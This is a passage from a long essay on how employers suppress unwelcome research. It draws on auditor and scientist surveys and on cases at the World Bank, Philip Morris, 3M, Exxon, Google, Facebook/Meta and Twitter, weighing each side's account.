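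Bob Rijkers worked for the World Bank, in a unit that reported to its chief economist, Pinelopi Goldberg. His co-authors worked at universities in Norway and Denmark. The paper passed an internal review by other researchers in November 2019, but the World Bank did not release it. In February 2020 *The Economist* reported, citing informed sources, that higher officials had blocked it. The World Bank told the magazine that it had legitimate concerns and had made no final decision, according to extracts in the blog post *Fired for Noting the Obvious*.

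Niels Johannesen, the co-author in Copenhagen, then posted a draft on his own website. A few hours later the World Bank released the paper. The World Bank (2020) said that the draft had gone through several reviews and "was improved as a result". The reviews may have improved it, but the paper had already passed a demanding review, and in the same statement the Bank described its working papers as often unfinished work meant to stimulate discussion. Even if the officials were hoping for a smaller estimate of the leak, the published figure was no lower than the roughly 5% in the draft that reached *The Economist*.

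In May the World Bank added that the paper could not identify how the money reached the havens or rule out legitimate explanations. This caveat is fair, because the data do not show who owned the deposits, but it is a better reason to add a paragraph to the paper than to withhold it. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2022.

It is less clear who backed the paper. A column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said Goldberg supported it, and Andersen and colleagues thank her in the published version, but they thank many others too. The press reports did not name the officials who reportedly blocked it. Goldberg had announced her resignation in February, after only 15 months in the job, and *The Economist* linked this to the paper. In Devex's *Experts warn against downgrading World Bank chief economist role*, sources at the World Bank gave another reason, which was that a new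 managing director was to oversee her office, cutting her direct link to the president. Goldberg told the Yale Daily News that she did not want to keep legitimising decisions she "fundamentally" disagreed with, which would fit either account.

Goldberg's support for the paper, if she gave it, was not enough to get it released on time. Johannesen could publish it because he had tenure at a university, although ProMarket noted that he relied on World Bank data for other projects and risked losing the goodwill of the Bank's officials. If Rijkers had written the paper alone, he would have had to defy his employer to publish it.

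## How is unwelcome work suppressed, how often, and by whom?

In the World Bank's dispute over a paper on aid and tax havens, outsiders could only guess which officials had held it up. Internal auditors, who report faults to their own employer, are better placed to say who tried to stop them. Their professional bodies have asked thousands of them about this.

### What managers tell auditors to do

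Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (2015), 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been ordered to stay out of a high-risk area. About a third said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else.

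An order to stay out of a risky area may do more damage than an order to change a finding, because the auditor never learns what was there. The 49% figure supports the earlier argument that a manager who wants to avoid trouble does best to act before there are results.

The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) mentions threats to dismiss auditors and even physical threats. Other auditors lost staff or budget and took this as a hint. Rittenberg also described pressure to keep a finding from certain people so that they could later deny knowing about it.

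The survey's 55% figure counts instructions, so it doesn't show how many auditors obeyed them or how many findings disappeared. At one large American retailer, the head of information technology wanted key findings deleted from a report on weak technical controls, but the head of audit was confident in the work and managed to report the findings. In other cases, a conversation with the executive settled the matter.

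Several heads of audit had seen their situation change quickly after a new chief executive or new directors arrived. Some said the company began to accept behaviour it used to reject. An auditor in that position has lost a sponsor even if the audit department keeps its budget and formal powers.

### Who applies the pressure

A much larger survey by the auditors' international institute, also in 2015, drew 14,518 respondents in 166 countries. Rittenberg analysed the answers about pressure in *Ethics and Pressure*. Of about 10,000 people who answered the main question, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding during their careers. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg suspects that many of these had felt pressure too, and he adds the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34%. That seems too high, since people decline questions for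 many reasons.

Among heads of audit the share was 29%, little more than half the 55% in the North American survey. North American auditors of all ranks reported about the same amount of pressure as the world average, so geography does not explain the difference. The wording may explain some of it, because "significantly modify a valid finding" is a stricter criterion than "modify an important finding". People who answer a questionnaire about the politics of auditing may also be more likely to have experienced pressure than people who answer a general one about their profession.

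The 2,564 auditors who had felt pressure then named its source. They could choose more than one.

| Source of pressure | Heads of audit | Directors and managers | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | 9% | 34% | 44% |
| Chief executive | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 9% | 7% |
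| Audit committee of the board | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Rittenberg writes that 87% of the heads of audit named at least one of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and operations management, and that 18% named the board or its audit committee. Each figure is exactly the sum of the percentages for the separate sources, so he may have counted some people twice. If many heads of audit chose two or three sources, the true first figure could be well below 87%. The second must be between 12% and 18%.

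Even 12% is a problem for anyone who relies on the board, because dual reporting to a board is a common remedy for pressure from executives, and it fails if the directors also want the finding changed. Directors can also fail an auditor by doing nothing. Peter Jones, who headed the Australian auditors' institute, said that auditors at the Commonwealth Bank had warned its audit committee, which ignored the warnings and did not pass them to the full board.

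The most revealing figure may be the 44% of staff auditors who named their own department as a source of pressure. A staff auditor's sponsor is normally the head of audit, who assigns the work, judges it and defends it to executives. Heads of audit are pressured mostly from above. They often pass that pressure on to junior staff, who may never learn that the chief executive complained first.

Rittenberg suggests a more innocent explanation, which is that inexperienced auditors raise trivial issues, write unclear drafts and fail to connect a fault to the business. A head of audit who removes a weak finding is doing the job properly, although the auditor who wrote it may sincerely remember it as valid. The survey can't distinguish these cases from ones where the head is passing down pressure. In both, the head of audit is the person best placed to defend a junior auditor's finding and the person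 most likely to change it, and the junior auditor can appeal only to someone more senior.

A smaller group of 278 described why they had come under pressure. At least 70% in both large and small departments said the finding would reflect badly on important operational managers. Far fewer cited executives' misuse of company money. This fits the unsurprising prediction that people resist findings that hurt them.

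Auditors who refused to back down seldom reported formal punishment; 4% reported budget cuts, and 1% each reported a demotion or a pay cut. More often, they reported informal penalties. A third said that they or their colleagues had been excluded from meetings, and 18% reported lost opportunities. Exclusion from meetings is a serious penalty for an auditor, who needs to know what the company is planning.

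### Later surveys of auditors

Surveys since 2015 give such different numbers that they are hard to combine. In a 2017 survey by South Africa's auditors' institute, 70% of respondents said they had felt pressure to "sweep things under the carpet" (TimesLIVE, *SA professionals get the jitters about reporting corruption*, 2017). The Australian institute asked about punishment instead. *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports that 14% of respondents had suffered sanctions for an unfavourable report, ranging from bullying to dismissal, and 45% had made findings on which managers failed to act promptly. Neither press account gives a sample size, and the Australian institute surveyed people at a conference, where those who had left the profession after a dispute were unlikely to be present.

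One Australian respondent described senior managers who wanted fewer audits each year because they did not want more unresolved problems on the list. Managers could defend this as saving work, and it would not require removing any existing finding.

The newest North American figures cover audit staffing and funding. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of 373 heads of audit surveyed said their staff had shrunk in 2025, up from 11% in 2024 and close to the 19% recorded in 2009. CFO Brew's *Internal auditors had a rough 2025* (2026) adds that 45% thought their funding mostly or completely sufficient, down from 53% a year earlier. These figures are not evidence of suppression, because a company that is cutting every department will cut its auditors too. But they do mean that a manager who wanted to underfund or understaff an audit team in 2025 could have done so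 without attracting much notice.

### Scientists and the people who pay them

Some scientists report treatment similar to what auditors face, although most, unlike auditors, don't expect resistance when they choose their profession. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, looked for such treatment in trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking and drug use. They identified 208 published trials and contacted the authors, half of whom replied.

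Each author answered seven questions about whether the trial's funder had tried to influence how they reported it, for example by delaying publication until after an election or asking for different conclusions. Of the 98 who answered, 18 (18%) reported at least one such event. The most common, reported by 9%, was reluctance to publish because the funder considered the results unfavourable.

Among authors funded by government bodies with other main duties, such as health departments, 28% reported a suppression event, the highest share for any type of funder. The figure for dedicated research agencies was 19%. A health department may have more at stake in a trial of its own programme than a research agency does. No author with industry funding reported an event, but this is not good evidence that industry suppresses less, because the groups were small and McCrabb and colleagues could not rule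 out chance for any of the differences.

These funders were mostly outside the researchers' own organisations. In *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*, Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020) asked 220 Australian respondents whether an employer had unduly modified their work, by making a substantial change that played down, hid or misled readers about harm to the environment. The respondents included 88 people at universities, 79 in government and 47 in industry (mostly environmental consultants and staff of non-governmental organisations). The answer was yes for 34% of those in government, 30% in industry and 5% in universities, which is about four people.

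Outright bans on speaking publicly about one's research were more common, affecting 52% of respondents in government, 38% in industry and 9% in universities. Universities rarely have a stake in whether a mine or dam goes ahead, and their scientists expect to publish. But one academic who proposed an article on the effects of mining found that the university disliked the idea because it was receiving money from a mining company.

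Employers altered internal communications and statements to the media more often than journal articles. One respondent complained that ministers were not getting full information because their advisers had "massaged" it. Journal articles are the easiest documents for an outsider to check, but a study of them alone would miss much of the interference, including cases where people at the top of an organisation want the truth and do not receive it.

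### Why none of these is a rate of suppression

Driscoll and colleagues advertised their survey through the Ecological Society of Australia and let people volunteer, so, as they acknowledge, their percentages cannot be applied to ecologists in general. A hypothetical example shows how far off such a figure could be. Suppose there are 1,000 ecologists and employers have interfered with 100 of them. If 60% of those 100 reply because they are angry, but only 20% of the other 900 do, the survey gets 240 replies. Sixty of them report interference, which is 25% instead of the true 10%.

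The bias can also go the other way. If fear or a confidentiality agreement keeps all but 10 of the affected ecologists from replying, the survey figure would be about 5%. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The comparison between universities and government is probably more reliable than either figure alone, but only if angry people were about as likely to volunteer in both.

McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true share of authors in their survey who had experienced suppression would be 9% if none of those who failed to reply had experienced it, and 59% if all of them had. They found the authors through published papers, so even this range excludes cases where a funder completely prevented publication.

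The figures also measure different things. McCrabb and colleagues asked about one named trial, so their figure is close to a rate per study. The auditors answered for their whole careers, which contain many findings. Suppose each important finding has a 1% chance of leading to an order to change it, independently of the others. A head of audit who has dealt with 80 such findings then has a 55% chance of having received at least one order, which matches what Rittenberg and Miller found. If the chance were 18% per finding, it would take only four findings to reach 55%.

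An 18% rate for single trials is therefore much more alarming than it looks beside similar percentages from surveys that cover several years of work. McCrabb and colleagues mention an earlier survey of Australian public health researchers, in which 21% reported suppression by a government funder over five and a half years, and one of Canadian government scientists, 24% of whom had been asked within five years to leave findings out of a report. One possible explanation for the similar rates is that interference repeatedly affects the same people, such as those who study alcohol policy, while most researchers never experience it.

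None of the surveys traced a particular finding from the person who ordered the work to the person who stopped it, but court records and interviews make this possible for a few companies.

### Nicotine at Philip Morris

In 1980 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. According to *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his sworn statement for the American government's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, the company's vice president for research was looking for a chemical similar to nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. DeNoble's job was to test candidates on rats, and he thought he would be making cigarettes safer.

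The company kept the work secret from the start. Staff brought the rats in at night or early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble could not discuss his experiments even with other scientists in the building. Only directors, vice presidents and some executives in New York could read his reports.

To compare the new chemicals with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first had to measure how rewarding nicotine was. They gave rats a lever that injected a dose into a vein, and the rats kept pressing it. The rats stopped when the researchers blocked nicotine's effects in the brain, but continued when they blocked its effects only in the rest of the body. Nicotine was a weak reward compared with cocaine, and DeNoble accepted that the test alone could not prove addiction. But government scientists used the same kind of test to judge whether a drug was likely to be abused, and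 the tobacco industry publicly denied that nicotine was addictive.

DeNoble's immediate superiors supported him. In January 1983, after a review that included the company's lawyers, the company allowed him to submit a paper on the lever experiment to *Psychopharmacology*. In March his manager, Jim Charles, recommended him for promotion. In the memo, Charles singled out a different experiment as most important for the industry, one in which rats showed no disturbance when they stopped receiving nicotine. DeNoble said this was the only study his managers encouraged him to publish.

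The journal accepted the lever paper and planned to print it in September. In July, Charles and the research director, Tom Osdene, told DeNoble to withdraw it. DeNoble recalled Charles saying that managers in New York thought the timing was wrong. The findings had not changed since January, but the company's legal position was getting worse. Smokers and their families had begun to sue, and on 1 August Rose Cipollone, who had lung cancer, filed what became a landmark case. Her lawyers could have used a paper by the company's own scientists against it.

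DeNoble had also presented his work to executives in New York. One of them, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". DeNoble testified that this meeting took place in late 1982, but the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994) dates it to June 1983. If the newspaper is right, the executives may have ordered the withdrawal soon after they learned of the results. If DeNoble is right, the company approved the paper after the meeting and changed its mind later, which would make the lawsuits a more likely cause.

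The company wanted to keep some of the research. DeNoble had found that acetaldehyde, another substance in cigarette smoke, made nicotine much more rewarding to rats, and executives asked him to find the best ratio of the two. The company treated this result as highly confidential but, by his account, was very interested in it. In September 1983 Charles and Osdene discussed moving the work to Switzerland, to a university or to an outside contractor. In November the company's president visited the laboratory and watched a rat press the lever. When the president asked if this meant nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

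In January 1984 managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory. On 5 April Charles called him in, praised his work, and told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals that day. DeNoble said the explanation was that his results conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. He returned the following week to open a safe and found the cages, equipment and data gone.

Philip Morris's research managers had commissioned the work and protected it for about three years, but they never had the power to overrule the legal department. The decision to stop the work seems to have come from executives and lawyers in New York. Charles and Osdene may well have argued against the closure in private, but they delivered each order, so from DeNoble's position the men who had protected him also shut him down.

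Philip Morris continued to control the results after DeNoble left. It refused him permission to publish in 1985 and sent warning letters when he and Mele spoke at two conferences in 1986. They had resubmitted the lever paper to *Psychopharmacology*, but withdrew it a second time under threat of legal action. The story became public in 1994 because DeNoble had shown the draft to a friend at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, Jack Henningfield, who told the head of the Food and Drug Administration about it. Congress then took an interest, and Philip Morris released DeNoble and Mele from their secrecy agreements so that they could testify.

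Philip Morris denied suppressing the research. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), the company said it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble, he had published five papers based on his nicotine work there, and it had told him not to publish only once, when he bypassed its review. It also denied that the research had found nicotine addictive. That denial is partly fair, given what DeNoble said about the test's limits. But the complaint about bypassed review can apply only to what he did after leaving, since the company had reviewed and approved the lever paper in 1983. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a federal judge later concluded that the tobacco companies had concealed and suppressed evidence that nicotine is addictive.

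Much of the detail comes from DeNoble, who had reason to resent the company. But Charles's memo confirms the restrictions on his reports, and the company's own letters confirm that it stopped him from publishing.

### Fluorochemicals at 3M

At Philip Morris, the managers who had backed the research stayed at the company and carried out the order to end it. At 3M, the manager who started the research retired before his superiors decided what to do about it.

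3M used long-lasting chemicals, now often called "forever chemicals", in products such as the fabric protector Scotchgard. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist...* (2024) tells the story of Kris Hansen, a chemist who joined the company in 1996. In 1997 her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to check whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. He had hired the laboratory to measure one of these chemicals, PFOS, in the blood of factory workers. It had also found PFOS in comparison samples from the American Red Cross, which should have contained none.

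She found PFOS in every sample. When she told Johnson, he said, "This changes everything," and shut his office door. Soon afterwards he announced that he would retire early.

His own boss, Dale Bacon, took over as Hansen's supervisor. He and other managers kept suggesting that she had contaminated her samples. She cleaned the laboratory and repeated her tests, even travelling to the company that made her instruments. 3M did fund the project, buying her three more of these expensive machines. The managers may have sincerely doubted a surprising result from a 28-year-old who had only recently finished her doctorate. Hansen settled the question by testing blood that should have contained no PFOS. She found none in some samples from rural China, or in blood collected before 3M began making the chemical.

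But some people at 3M already knew much of this. In the late 1970s its scientists had found that PFOS could kill rats and monkeys, and one of them, Richard Newmark, had confirmed that it was in the blood of the general public. In 1998 Newmark told Hansen that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. Honest doubt is therefore a reasonable explanation only for managers who had never heard of the earlier work.

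Early in 1999 Bacon invited Hansen to present her results to the chief executive, Livio DeSimone. She remembers the executives asking who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, while DeSimone appeared to fall asleep. Afterwards, she says, Bacon told her that another scientist would lead the work on PFOS. She was now to do only the experiments a supervisor requested, show the data only to that supervisor, and not ask what the results meant. Several members of her team moved to other jobs.

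Many researchers want a sponsor to give them direct access to the chief executive. Hansen had that access, but it did not help her because nobody in the room supported her.

Her findings still got out, because American law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a product poses a substantial risk. In May 1998 3M had reported the PFOS in blood samples without telling Hansen, and a year later it reported 14 related chemicals that her team had found. It said it saw no substantial risk, and its 1998 letter left out the animal studies from the 1970s. Under pressure from the EPA, 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. In 2006 it paid a penalty of $1.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, after the agency accused it of repeatedly failing to report harms promptly. The legal duty did more to get Hansen's results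 out than any manager did, although 3M still chose what to put in the letters.

Johnson's part became clear only when the reporter Sharon Lerner found him more than 20 years later. He told her that he had discovered PFOS in the public's blood in the 1970s and had tried to persuade several executives to stop making the chemical. He had also kept quiet outside the company, calling himself a "loyal soldier". When he hired the outside laboratory, he knew it would test ordinary blood for comparison and find PFOS. "It was time," he said. Before leaving, he gave Hansen the job of proving it thoroughly.

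Johnson therefore sponsored the study in the sense that he chose the topic and supplied the people and equipment. He did not protect Hansen or warn her that she would need protection, and she faced the anger in his place. When Lerner pointed this out, Johnson answered, "I didn't say I was a nice guy." His retirement seems to have had the opposite effect to the one suggested by the earlier example, in which a sponsor close to retirement would bury a finding because exposure would hurt her successor instead of her. Johnson no longer had to fear losing his job for starting the study.

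Johnson may have planned less than he now claims, since people tend to remember their motives kindly after so long. But his account of events closely matched Hansen's, and a 1991 report from Johnson to Bacon shows that both men knew of work on measuring PFOS in biological fluids years before Hansen arrived. Bacon said he did not remember the specifics of what Hansen described. Newmark could not remember her at all, and DeSimone died in 2017. 3M did not answer most of Lerner's questions. It said it was "proactively managing PFAS", the family of chemicals that includes PFOS, and that its approach had evolved with the science and with what society and regulators expected.

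### Exxon's climate research

Philip Morris and 3M kept results from the public. The oil company Exxon let its scientists publish some of theirs, but its executives spoke as if the science were much weaker. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate (*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). On average the scientists had expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened.

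Many of these projections circulated in internal reports and briefings for managers, so executives could easily have read them. Others appeared in scientific journals, so Exxon did not hide its research altogether. But few voters read those journals, and for years the company told the public that climate models were too uncertain to justify strong action. Exxon's scientists had money, data and often permission to publish, but no say over the company's advertisements or its executives' speeches. The company, now ExxonMobil, has replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

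## What happened to unwelcome research inside Google, Facebook and Twitter?

Exxon let its climate scientists publish in journals. Google likewise gave its AI researchers considerable freedom to write papers, and its reputation in AI rested partly on that work. In 2020 it refused to approve a paper about the risks of a technology it was developing. Facebook and Twitter also employed people to study harm from their own products. Most of the AI ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were anonymous, but at Google, Facebook and Twitter the people who backed the research, and those who overruled them, can often be named.

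### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. They reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager they considered an ally (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others.

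The paper was about large language models, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. It contained no new experiment, but argued that developers were making these models bigger without weighing the energy they used, that nobody could properly check so much text for prejudice, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019, and its researchers had invented much of the method behind such models.

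Gebru said Google told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, NDTV reported. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he objected that the team had submitted it for review one day before the deadline, rather than the standard two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient.

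Dean's scientific objection was probably sincere. The following year he co-wrote a paper arguing that a well-known estimate of the emissions from training one model was far too high. But missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper he had objected to. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

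Gebru replied that she would stay only if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had criticised the paper, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an angry email, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, in which she told them that "writing more documents" would only tire them out. Google then ended her employment. In the statement VentureBeat quotes, Dean said the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru says it was a firing, because she had asked to discuss a date after her holiday and lost access to her email before she got back. Both sides agree that she had offered to leave under some conditions and that Google chose to make her departure immediate.

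Bengio does not seem to have had a say in Gebru's departure. Gebru wrote on Twitter that her manager's manager had told Gebru's staff she was leaving, and Bengio said publicly that he was "stunned", according to CIO Africa. In a letter obtained by Bloomberg (2020), a group of researchers asked Google to remove Megan Kacholia, the vice president above Bengio, from their reporting chain, writing that they had "lost trust in her as a leader". In February 2021 Google put the team under another vice president, Marian Croak, which reduced Bengio's responsibilities. It then dismissed Mitchell, who had used a script to search her emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. According to Fortune (2021), Google said it dismissed her because she had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network.

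Bengio resigned in April after about 14 years at the company, according to Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*. His farewell email did not mention either woman, according to The Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team*. Linking his resignation to their departures is therefore a guess, but a reasonable one, because he had lost responsibility for the team two months earlier.

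Bengio's authority lasted only until his superiors cared about the outcome, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. He could let the team choose its subjects, but the release of this paper depended on Kacholia and Dean.

The paper came out in March 2021 anyway. Bender did not work for Google and could publish without its permission, much as a university co-author had posted the World Bank's paper on aid and tax havens. Mitchell appeared under a thinly disguised name, and some other contributors had removed their names because their employer required it. The dispute probably brought the paper far more readers.

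### "Strike a positive tone"

Google had already begun to supervise papers more closely. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a "sensitive topics" review, which employees said had started that June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or categories of race, gender and political affiliation. Other sensitive topics included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. The review was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets.

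In at least three cases, Google asked for changes to a paper so that it would not put the company's technology in a negative light. One of the papers studied recommendation systems, which suggest videos and articles to users. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, but the published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

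The change affected more than framing, because a reader of the final version would not learn what had worried the researchers. The requirement to consult lawyers before starting research may have had a larger effect, but there would be no earlier draft to compare with the final version.

After the protests, Google promised to make the process clearer. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and that an executive told staff most papers would need no extra vetting. The papers that did need it would presumably include those most likely to embarrass the company.

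### Facebook breaks up its civic integrity team

At Facebook, Samidh Chakrabarti led a team of about 200 people who worked on election interference, misinformation and similar problems. According to *Time* magazine, they had an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. On 2 December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, the company broke up the team and moved its members into other groups. Facebook said it was combining them with a larger organisation so that more of the company could use their work. Chakrabarti left the following year.

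This may have been an ordinary reorganisation, and there is no sign that it was a response to any one finding. But the team lost a leader who could argue for all of its work. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later said that when Facebook broke it up, she stopped trusting the company to spend what was needed to keep its platform from being dangerous. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to American authorities and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021.

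The best-known documents were about Instagram, which Facebook owns. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than harmed. Facebook was right about who was counted, but the twelfth problem was body image, and Facebook published the slide only after somebody leaked it.

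In other documents, researchers warned that Facebook's 2018 changes to how it ranked posts had rewarded outrage. The *Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement. These researchers had data, staff and readers at the top of the company, but they lacked someone who could make the company act on the results.

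In NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a contractor, blames a culture created by Zuckerberg that made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety features. He testified in 2026 that only Zuckerberg could have changed this. Béjar was a leading witness for the states suing Meta, so he was hardly neutral. But Zuckerberg does control a majority of the shareholder votes, so a researcher he disagrees with cannot expect the board to overrule him.

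*Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* (Duffy, 2026) describes a 2018 plan for a public audit of features that might cause compulsive use. Employees wanted outside experts to make the audit credible, but worried that one candidate, the former Google ethicist Tristan Harris, might suggest changes that product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit, but says that other research on the subject led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

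### Project Mercury

The clearest allegation that Meta suppressed a research result is in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, a November 2025 court filing by lawyers for American school districts. The filing drew on documents that Meta had to hand over.

In 2020 Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen ran a study code-named Project Mercury. Jacobs explains in *Meta shut down an internal study* that they asked selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week and then surveyed them. Accounts of the filing differ on whether the study also covered Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others).

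According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), the filing says Meta did not publish the result, called off further work, and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the answers. Yet staff told Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour. DeNoble's experience at Philip Morris helps explain that comparison.

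Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a post quoted by Fast Company, he wrote that the study found that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" without it. He later called the study only a pilot within a larger piece of research, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026).

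Stone's objection is serious. Patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but everyone who gives up Facebook knows they have. If they have read for years that Facebook makes people unhappy, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. A comparison group that keeps using Facebook does not remove this problem.

But every study of this kind has the same flaw, and Meta took part in a much larger one that same year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that academics and Meta staff ran before the 2020 election. Users who left Facebook for six weeks improved by a small amount, 0.06 standard deviations, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with users who left for one week. Meta had agreed in advance that the academics would have the final say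 over what they published, whereas Project Mercury's researchers needed Meta's approval. This doesn't prove that Meta stopped Mercury because of its findings, but the flaw evidently didn't prevent the larger study from being published.

The filing also accuses Meta of telling Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If the participants were mostly adults, the statement could have been literally true, but it would still have left out something members of Congress would want to know.

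### What the courts have decided

No verdict has established why Meta stopped Project Mercury. In May 2026, Meta settled the first of the school districts' cases to reach a trial date, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, according to Geo News' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

Juries had by then decided two related cases against Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found the company liable for misleading the public about safety, with penalties of $375 million (Thubron's *Meta settles a lawsuit that said it addicted students*). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted as a child. A judge denied Google and Meta a new trial in that case in June, and Meta told reporters it expected to win on appeal (CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media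 addiction case*).

A group of 29 states also sued Meta in 2023, after the *Journal*'s stories. In June 2026 the judge refused to end their main claims before trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites 2019 emails to Zuckerberg about problematic use. It also quotes an employee who had brought up dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, in a review. The employee complained that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "doesn't want to hear it". At that stage the judge had to read the evidence in the states' favour, so her order means only that a jury could reasonably believe them.

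Meta settled in the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change its platforms for minors, but denied the allegations (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Atkins, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, 2026).

More documents may come out. Meta has withheld many as confidential communications with its lawyers, and the plaintiffs accuse it of a "culture of privilege abuse". Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. Atkins (2026) also reports, in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*, that Meta agreed in October to let an independent official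 review potentially thousands of these documents again.

In a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior data analyst at Meta said that the company should keep its user research internal because he had watched people misinterpret it after a "famous leak" (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). His concern was reasonable in the case of the Instagram slide. But if a company keeps its research internal, fewer outsiders can correct its mistakes, and its researchers depend even more on their managers.

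### Twitter publishes a finding about itself

In October 2021 Twitter released a study showing that its own ranking system favoured one side of politics, and described the result on its company blog. Google and Facebook had avoided publicising unwelcome findings like this.

The study was possible because Twitter, when it began ranking the posts in users' main feeds in 2016, left a random group of about 1% of users with a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) compared the reach of politicians' tweets in that group with their reach in a randomly chosen group with ranked feeds. They called the difference amplification. Amplification of 0% means that ranking made no difference to a tweet's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

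Researchers at Twitter studied how its ranking system amplified tweets from elected legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In every country but Germany, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives by about 167% and the Liberals by about 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives by about 176% and Labour by about 112%. The researchers could not establish why. The system learned from what users responded to, so the gap may have arisen because right-leaning politicians wrote tweets that drew more reactions.

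Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, and her colleague Luca Belli presented the result publicly and said that finding the cause would be harder. The company's leaders supported this openness. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, had already told the US Senate that people should be able to choose how an algorithm ranked their feeds.

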